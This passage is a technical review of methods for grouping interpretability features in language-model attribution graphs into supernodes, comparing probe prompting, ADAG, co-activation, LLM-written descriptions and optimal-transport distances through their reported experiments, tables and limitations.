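Features that respond alike may still not do what their shared name suggests. Birardi and Paulo tested such names in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026), using about 45,000 interventions on Gemma 2 2B. Each test used two prompts of the same kind, such as one for the capital of the state containing Dallas and one for the capital of the state containing Oakland. While the model processed the first prompt, they multiplied the features in that prompt's groups by −2 and amplified the matching groups from the second prompt, by a factor of 20 by default. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained the second prompt's answer or a recognisable part of it.

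The prompts came from four domains. They asked for state capitals, the authors of books with a given character, the founders of companies that make a given product, and the first names of painters. As a control, the experimenters swapped random features from outside all the concept groups, with the same number of features in each layer. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* gives these success rates:

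| Domain | Pairs | Labelled, default | Random, default | Labelled, best attempt | Random, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2,450 | 31.4% | 4.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 0.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 0.0% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

In the last two columns, the labelled groups had more chances to succeed than the random features, because the experimenters took the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair but the best of only three random samples. They also searched for the best amplification strength in both cases. The default columns don't have this problem, and they still show a clear gap for states and products, but only a small one for books and paintings. The two random rates for states can't come from the same runs and scoring, because the best of several attempts can't succeed less often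 than an average one. Both are far below the rates for the labelled groups.

Success depended heavily on which groups were swapped. For states, swapping the groups for the state and the capital worked for 43.6% of pairs before any search over strengths, and adding the group for the city lowered this to 31.5%. For books, adding the group for the character to those for the book and the author lowered success from 66.7% to 5.6%. Groups for words in the prompt seem to represent the model's input, so amplifying them interferes with the new answer.

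Random features removed the old answer nearly as often as labelled ones. In swaps between states, it disappeared 83% of the time with random features and 93% with labelled ones, and for books the random features removed it more often. Deleting a group is therefore a much weaker test of its label than swapping it.

A second control tested whether the random features failed because they had little influence on the output. It used the most influential features in each graph, adding them until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups. It succeeded for only 4.2% of state pairs and 4.4% of book pairs.

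The Dallas prompt also allowed a comparison with groups made by a person. The experimenters tried to make prompts about 49 other states produce "Austin", and succeeded for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human groups. When they shuffled the labels of the human groups, the same 22 features succeeded for none. The labels are useful because they identify which features to amplify and which to leave alone. Amplifying the 21 most influential features in the Dallas graph together worked for only 6% of states. In an earlier run, those features worked for 63% when they kept their automatic labels and the experimenters could use the seven combinations.

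The automatic method amplified about 97 features per swap and the human method amplified only 4, with almost the same success, so many of the extra features may have been unnecessary. But in swaps towards the founder of Facebook, amplifying only the most influential feature failed, as did amplifying the top three, five or ten, while amplifying all 67 sometimes succeeded.

Names can also depend on the prompt. When a feature appeared in the graphs for two US cities, it had the same name in both about 77% of the time. In another 16% of cases, the name changed to suit the new prompt. For example, 15 features that were "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph became "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph. These features may promote state capitals in general, and their names describe their role in one graph.

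### Comparing causes and effects with ADAG

The rules of probe prompting are based only on where features fire. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also measures each node's effect on the output. Its nodes are single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the same procedure could group dictionary features.

Suppose a neuron has value $v$ on a prompt. Let $x_i$ be the vector for input token $i$, and let $y_j$ be the model's raw score for candidate next token $j$. The neuron's attribution profile consists of two lists of numbers:

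$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial v}{\partial x_i}, \qquad c_j = v\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial v}$$

The first list gives the estimated contribution of each input token to the neuron's value, and the second gives the neuron's estimated contribution to each output score. As in an attribution graph, the calculation holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for that prompt.

Profiles can capture influences that are easy to miss in example texts, where readers tend to look at the words next to the peak activation. In a random sample of neurons, the eight preceding tokens explained the activity well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects can also be distant. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the prediction was made.

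To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity $s_a$ between their input lists and $s_c$ between their output lists. It sets negative values to zero, which the formula marks with a plus sign, and takes the harmonic mean:

$$h = \frac{2\, s_a^+ s_c^+}{s_a^+ + s_c^+}$$

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 but an effect similarity of 0.1, then $h = 0.18/1.0 = 0.18$. An arithmetic mean would give 0.5, the same as for a pair that scores 0.5 on both. If the effect similarity is negative, $h$ is zero however similar the inputs are.

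ADAG averages $h$ over the prompts in which both neurons are important enough to remain in the graph. If there are no such prompts, their similarity is zero. Because the average ignores all other prompts, a pair that appears together only once and has similar profiles there can score as highly as a pair with similar profiles throughout the dataset.

The next step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network. Let $A$ be the table of similarities and $D$ a diagonal table with the total strength of each neuron's links. ADAG computes

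$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, and finds the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. These give every neuron $k$ coordinates, and neurons with strong links to one another get similar coordinates. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the neurons into $k$ clusters. Two neurons with no direct similarity can still end up in one cluster if others connect them. The researchers choose $k$ by hand. They used 64 for questions about state capitals and 256 for additions, so the method doesn't determine how many concepts a graph contains.

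Arora and colleagues tested the parts of this procedure on the capitals questions. They wanted clusters of similar size, which they measured by the standard deviation of the sizes divided by the mean. They also wanted high silhouette scores and few opposing pairs, meaning two neurons in one cluster whose effects have opposite signs on every output. With 64 clusters, the results included:

| Method | Variation in size | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
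|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, with $D$ | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Arithmetic mean, with $D$ | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, without dividing by $D$ | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Arithmetic mean, without dividing by $D$ | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

(Both arithmetic means set negative averages to zero.)

Dividing by $D$ mattered much more than the choice of mean. Without the division, cluster sizes varied so much that the higher silhouette scores have little value. The harmonic mean helped more with 16 clusters, where it lowered the share of opposing pairs from 1.3% to 0.1%. Opposing pairs are defined strictly, so two neurons that disagree on all but one output don't count. A silhouette score of 0.19 is also low, which means many neurons lie near the border between clusters.

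ADAG then describes each cluster automatically. It averages the members' profiles and gives a language model the prompts with the most influential input tokens highlighted. The model proposes descriptions, and a second model predicts the attributions from each description alone. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the true attributions. It describes output effects separately in the same way, and another model condenses the two descriptions into a short label.

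On eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question, the best of 20 automatic descriptions per group had an average correlation of 0.77 for inputs, compared with 0.78 for an expert's descriptions. For outputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. Choosing the best of 20 automatic descriptions may have put the expert at a disadvantage.

In the full test on capitals, the model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Silencing the cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Silencing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Silencing most other clusters had little effect, which serves as an informal control. The results match the main finding from the hand-made graph, that the model handles the place and the kind of answer separately.

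However, the "Dallas Texas" cluster seems to combine two groups that the hand-made graph keeps apart, possibly because their neurons have similar profiles. If "Dallas" activates Texas neurons, which then promote "Austin", both the Dallas and the Texas neurons have "Dallas" as an input and "Austin" as an output. The profiles leave out the order of the steps in between, so a researcher would still need the edges between individual nodes to show that the model goes from Dallas to Texas before it reaches Austin.

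Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to find groups of neurons that make a model more or less likely to give harmful medical advice.

### Features that fire together across layers

A simpler way to find groups is to look only at which features fire on the same tokens. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, using a separate sparse autoencoder with 16,384 entries for each layer. Their prompts gave a few solved examples and then a question, such as "The capital city of China is".

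For each layer, they kept the features that were among the five strongest on any token. They linked features in adjacent layers whose values across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large text corpus and treated each remaining connected set as a component. The component for China spans nearly all layers. Since every layer's dictionary describes the same residual stream, such a component probably includes many copies of one signal that the model carries forward.

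Because the correlations come from short prompts, they can be high even for features that respond to different things in other texts. For example, if two features each fire only on the word "China" in a prompt, their correlation across that prompt is exactly 1. Some components had puzzling members. No component from the prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain. Deng and colleagues attribute such cases to unreliable descriptions and features with several meanings, but the linking rule could also be responsible.

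The method finds components automatically, but Deng and colleagues themselves chose which ones stood for concepts, such as China, and relations, such as "capital of". They deleted the components one at a time, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and selected from those with a large effect, usually only two or three per prompt. For countries and translations, they kept only the features that recurred across prompts.

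They then asked new questions, silenced the component for one concept or relation, and amplified another. For example, silencing China and amplifying Nigeria in a question about China's main language changed the answer to "English". The success rates were:

| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
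| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, using only the most influential feature for each concept or relation achieved 83%, 83% and 75%. The other features in a component therefore contribute, but one feature produces most of the effect. In the verb task, no attempt to switch to the synonym or past-tense relation succeeded. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model may handle such relations in attention heads instead.

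The verb components were also less specific than the country components. Deleting verb components lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 73% on country facts and to 64% on translation. Deleting country components lowered accuracy on translation only to 93% and left accuracy on verbs at 100%. So the same rule for linking features can produce a fairly clean group in one task and a mixture in another.

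### Duplicates, absorbed features and opposing effects

The three methods should treat the main kinds of overlap differently, although the experiments did not test these cases directly. Near-duplicates with the same firing pattern and effect are the easiest to group. Probe prompting gives them the same role and name, and ADAG gives them similarities near 1. Co-activation never links two features in the same layer directly, but both would usually correlate with the same feature in the next layer and join the same group through it.

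Fragments that fire in different contexts, like the "during" features in Haiku, are harder to group. Probe prompting could label them all "Say (during)" if the same word follows their peak activations in the probes, grouping them across graphs. ADAG gives two fragments no direct similarity if they never appear in the same graph, so only intermediate nodes could connect them. The co-activation method would drop them when researchers keep only the features that recur across prompts.

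All three methods have trouble grouping a child feature with the parent it has absorbed, such as a feature for "short" and one for words starting with S. The parent is missing from the graph for "short", so no grouping of that graph's nodes can include it. Using several prompts helps only a little, because probe prompting would name the child "short" and the parent after whichever S word activates it most, and grouping by co-activation would keep the two apart.

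ADAG could, in principle, reunite the absorbed pair through a third node. Suppose a later feature promotes the answer "S" for every word that starts with S. Its inputs and effects might resemble the child's on a prompt about "short" and the parent's on a prompt about "snake". Spectral clustering might then put all three in one cluster. This would restore the concept but also merge features that recognise the letter with one that promotes saying it, much as the Dallas and Texas neurons seem to have merged.

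ADAG has a clearer advantage when features have the same cause but opposite effects. If "Dallas" activates one feature that promotes "Austin" and another that suppresses it, ADAG gives the pair a similarity of zero. Probe prompting could give both features the same name because it does not measure their effects. Grouping by co-activation could put them in one component for the same reason, and amplifying that component might then barely change the answer.

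## Grouping graph nodes by their descriptions or by matching them

Two other methods start, as a person would, with the texts on which each feature fires. Patel and colleagues have a language model describe every feature and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) instead computes a distance between features from the model's activations on those texts. Both methods group features without first measuring what each one causes on the prompt.

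### Describing features and sorting the descriptions

Patel and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 2B and a separate transcoder for each layer. For each feature in a pruned graph, they gave GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, five texts that strongly activate the feature and a list of the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. GPT-5 mini then wrote a label and a brief explanation. One label for the Dallas prompt is "Texas (state)". Another is "say capital city", for a feature that fires on words such as "in" and "the" just before the name of a capital.

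The same language model groups these descriptions in three passes, each of which also takes the prompt and the three most likely next tokens as input. The first pass proposes named groups from the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, leaving out irrelevant features. The second takes the remaining features in batches of 50 and puts each into an existing group, or occasionally a new one, or leaves it ungrouped. The third merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

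The instructions contain many judgements about what makes a good group. They require separate groups for features that promote a word, features that suppress it, and features that represent the thing it refers to. Purely grammatical features usually remain ungrouped. How finely to divide a topic depends on the prompt. For a prompt about Dallas, Texas might have its own group while the neighbouring southern states share one.

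Grouping nodes by their descriptions should reunite some fragments. For example, the three features that fire on "Digital" in the acronym prompt would probably get similar descriptions. Absorption is harder to detect, because a description of the "short" feature would probably leave out that it also carries the direction for the letter S.

The process costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. Annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours.

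### Comparison with 15 hand-made graphs

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer. The prompts included analogies, simple sums and questions about Michael Jordan's sport. For every group, a language model condensed the members' descriptions into one. A language model judge then took two tests. In feature detection, it had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of the group. In text detection, it had to pick the five of ten texts that activated the group's features.

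| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| By the method, top 50 nodes | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| By the method, all nodes | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

Guessing would give 10% and 50%. The fairest comparison is between people and the method on the top 50 nodes, since these groups are similar in size. The method leads in feature detection partly because it groups features by the same kind of description that the judge sees. People could also use the connections in the graph, which this test does not take into account. The two are equal in text detection, which uses the original texts.

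The wrong options in both tests came from ungrouped features in the same graph, so the tests don't measure whether the borders between groups are right. If someone split a Texas group in half at random, each half might score as well as the whole. This choice of wrong options may also explain part of the rise to 93.4% when the method grouped all the nodes. A thorough grouping leaves few relevant features outside the groups, which makes the wrong options easier to rule out. People grouped only about 34 features per graph and probably left many related ones among the wrong options.

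### Recovering the middle step

In a second experiment, where the right answer was clearer, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The method produced a group for the right state or country on 97 of them. In two of the other three graphs, the relevant features were present but the method had not grouped them. The third graph contained no relevant features after pruning.

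They then changed the values of all the features in these groups. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, including on prompts that the model had initially got wrong. This is good evidence that the groups contain features that matter. But the experiment had no control with random groups of the same size. It also changed each group as a whole, so it doesn't show that every member contributes.

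The method depends on units that a language model can describe. When Patel and colleagues applied it to Gemma's neurons on the same 100 prompts, it grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a Vermont group and the neuron graph didn't. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept. A neuron without a clear description can still affect the answer, so an annotated graph may omit part of the mechanism.

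### A search through Wikipedia

Cheap annotation makes it possible to search for interesting graphs without choosing the prompts by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages, which at 5 cents each would cost about $50. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated the graphs on criteria such as hidden intermediate concepts and competing answers. The researchers used the ratings to select ten graphs for review and found two interesting.

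One prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph had several groups related to rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. Gemma's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", and Patel and colleagues suggest that Gemma was planning ahead. But a highway that follows the north branch of something already suggests a river, and they did not test the idea by changing the river features. The other prompt was about an Academy Award, and its graph had separate groups for animation, documentaries and other films, which matched Gemma's most likely answers.

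The method led to two discoveries in 1,000 graphs, and Patel and colleagues treat it as a way to generate hypotheses. Nobody reviewed 990 of the graphs, so we don't know how many interesting ones the ratings missed.

### Coherent groups that miss the arithmetic

Addition is a harder test because Lindsey and colleagues had already found part of the mechanism. One pathway adds single digits exactly, while a parallel pathway estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 addition prompts and looked for groups that described steps like these.

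Of 1,885 groups, only 12 had names that a language model classified as an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% were named after digits or symbols in the prompt, and 29% after the act of saying a number. The groups in two example graphs included "year digits", "digits and currency" and "plus as 'at least'". Yet the feature detection score on 20 of these graphs was 87%. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

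The descriptions are a likely cause, because five ordinary texts containing numbers can show that a feature responds to digits but are unlikely to show which combinations of digits activate it. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled many addition features for the same reason until they checked the features on all pairs of numbers.

### Why a description does not establish a shared role

A high detection score means a judge can recognise a group's members from one description. Suppose three features fire on names of Texan cities, but the first promotes "Austin", the second promotes "Houston" and the third suppresses "Austin". The description "cities in Texas" would fit all three, and a judge could easily tell them from unrelated features. But merging them would combine features with different and even opposite effects. The lists of promoted tokens might show the difference, but mainly for features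 in late layers.

Descriptions can also fit directions that the network doesn't use. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. One of these dictionaries scored 0.88 on a test of how well descriptions predict where features fire, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe an older case in which one coordinate of the language model BERT had three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of texts.

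The annotation method also ignores each node's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections. If one feature fires on both "Dallas" and "is", as in the hand-made Gemma graph, its two nodes have the same description, although they may play different roles. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, instead uses language-model agents that follow the graph's edges to answer a question, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features.

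### A distance based on where features fire

Cao and colleagues avoid written descriptions altogether. For each feature $i$, they find the 500 tokens in a large sample of text on which it fires most strongly. Each token $t$ gets a weight equal to its share of the feature's total value on those tokens:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{f_i(x_t)}{\sum_s f_i(x_s)}$$

They also give each token a position $z_t$ by joining the model's activations at that token from all layers into one long vector. A feature is then a set of weighted points in this space, and the distance between two features is the least effort needed to move the weight of one onto the points of the other:

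$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{t,s} \pi_{ts}\, \|z_t - z_s\|$$

Here $\pi_{ts}$ is the amount of weight that moves from token $t$ to token $s$, and the row and column sums of $\pi$ must equal the two features' token weights. This is optimal transport again, applied to the tokens of two features instead of the features of two dictionaries.

A one-dimensional example shows why the method keeps all the points instead of averaging them. Suppose one feature fires equally at positions 0 and 4, and another fires only at 2. Both average 2, so comparing averages would treat them as identical. But moving the first feature's weight onto the second's point gives a distance of $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. The method therefore separates a feature with two unrelated meanings from one whose meaning lies between them.

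The distance handles some kinds of redundancy well. Two features in different layers have distance 0 if they fire on the same tokens in the same proportions, even if their decoder directions are unrelated, so the method can join copies of a signal that recur from layer to layer. Fragments that never fire on the same token can also be close if the model's activations on their tokens are similar, whereas co-activation misses such fragments.

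But the calculation leaves out what a feature writes. Two features that fire on the same tokens but have opposite effects on the answer also have a distance of 0, whereas ADAG would keep them apart.

### Shrinking a circuit tenfold

Cao and colleagues group the nodes of a circuit by computing the distance between every pair and applying agglomerative clustering. This method starts with each node in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups until a chosen number remains. In the main tests, they reduced circuits of 50 nodes to five groups and circuits of 200 nodes to 20, and for the Dallas prompt they reduced 50 nodes to seven groups. They chose these numbers in advance, so the tenfold reduction in the main tests doesn't measure how redundant the nodes were.

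They tested the groups on circuits for 200 prompts in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small. A language model wrote a caption for a group from up to three of its features. It was then given other members of the group, mixed with an equal number of features from other groups, and had to identify which ones belonged to the group. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Grouping by | Gemma, 50 nodes | GPT-2, 50 nodes | Gemma, 200 nodes | GPT-2, 200 nodes |
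|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 60.5% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 73.7% |
| Cosine of decoder directions | 51.9% | 69.0% | 55.2% | 71.8% |
| Distance between scaled decoder directions | 54.9% | 55.7% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| A language model | 58.2% | 65.4% | – | – |

Optimal transport was best or nearly best in every column, but its scores are modest. They are not comparable with the 80.8% that Patel and colleagues reported, because this test is stricter. The caption comes from different group members than the ones the judge has to identify, and the wrong options come from neighbouring groups. The language model in the last row also worked under different conditions from theirs, since it had to place every feature in one of exactly five groups. Comparing average positions instead of whole distributions lowered optimal transport's score in all four columns, by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points.

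The clustering has no category for ungrouped nodes either. Cao and colleagues prove that assigning a feature to the group with the nearest centre is reliable if the error in estimating the feature's distribution is less than half the gap between its distances to the nearest and next nearest centres. They recommend leaving features with a small gap ungrouped or marking them as uncertain, but their clustering does neither. It also merges groups step by step instead of assigning features to fixed centres, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover it.

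### What the merged circuit preserves

For the related task of matching features between layers, Cao and colleagues test substituting one feature for another. If the two features have the same meaning, the substitution should do little harm to the model's predictions. Cao and colleagues do not test whether a merged circuit reproduces the model's output.

This check was insensitive to the quality of the matches. When they matched features between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, a language model judged 58.6% of the matches from optimal transport to be similar in meaning, compared with 20.4% of those from the cosine of decoder directions. Yet the prediction loss after replacement was about 2.75 for both methods, with a difference of only 0.0001. Replacement therefore provides little evidence about which matches are right, and none about merged groups.

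Cao and colleagues ran a more informative test on arithmetic. They recorded how features in layer 19 of Gemma fired on the 100 sums of two single-digit numbers, which made patterns such as "the first number is 5" visible. Ten volunteers compared matches from several methods without knowing which method produced each, and they preferred those from optimal transport by a wide margin. Gemma evidently has features with specific arithmetic patterns, which suggests that the vague labels in the addition graphs came at least partly from the descriptions. However, the two studies used different dictionaries, and the volunteers judged pairs of features within one layer, not groups in a circuit.

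### Four tests for a supernode

Arora and colleagues chose criteria for ADAG's clusters, but noted that it was unclear in advance what properties a good supernode should have. Anyone who wants to treat a group as a single concept or step can apply four tests.

A short description should identify the group's members, including members that its writer, whether a person or a model, has not seen. Both methods come with a test of this kind, though only Cao and colleagues clearly separate the members used to write the description from those used to test it. A description should also fit what the group does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes amplifying a feature and, separately, two random ones, then checking whether a description matches the resulting text. The same procedure could test a group.

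The members should also have a shared causal effect, which silencing a whole group cannot establish. A better test would change each member alone and compare the effects on the same later nodes and outputs, with random features from the same layers as a control. Patel and colleagues report only whole-group changes, and only for the groups that represent the state or country. Cao and colleagues report no such test for their groups.

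A third requirement is that groups stay stable on new prompts. Some change is normal, since *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that graphs for the same concept shared a core but otherwise differed from prompt to prompt. The features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) adds that the recovered circuit can also change with the estimation method and the data. The 97 successes of Patel and colleagues show that their method works on many prompts, but each prompt had a different state or country, so they don't show that one group keeps its members. Cao and colleagues tested this more directly by counting how often pairs of features landed in the same group across related prompts. They found recurring groups for opening brackets and the ends of HTML tags, but they present only selected examples and no overall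 rate.

Finally, little should be lost when one node replaces the group. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) describes a general measure, the abstraction error, which compares the results of simplifying a causal model before and after a calculation. For example, suppose two features with values $f_1$ and $f_2$ contribute $0.9 f_1 + 0.1 f_2$ to a later node. On one prompt the values are 4 and 2, so the contribution is 3.8. A merged node with the value $4 + 2 = 6$ and a weight of $3.8/6 \approx 0.63$ reproduces this. On another prompt the values are 0 and 6, so the true contribution is 0.6, but the merged node still has the value 6 and predicts 3.8.

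A merged node can therefore always fit the prompt it was built on, and the loss appears only when the features' proportions change. Merging would lose nothing if the two original weights were equal or the features' values always rose and fell together. Neither Patel and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report this kind of loss.

Existing scores for whole graphs do not measure how well features are divided into groups. Birardi and Paulo report that 53% of the influence from the input to the output in their Dallas graph passes through grouped features, compared with 30% in the hand-made version. However, their groups contain 458 features, while the hand-made groups contain 21. The score depends on which features are grouped but not on how they are divided among the groups, so putting every feature into a single group would give the highest score.
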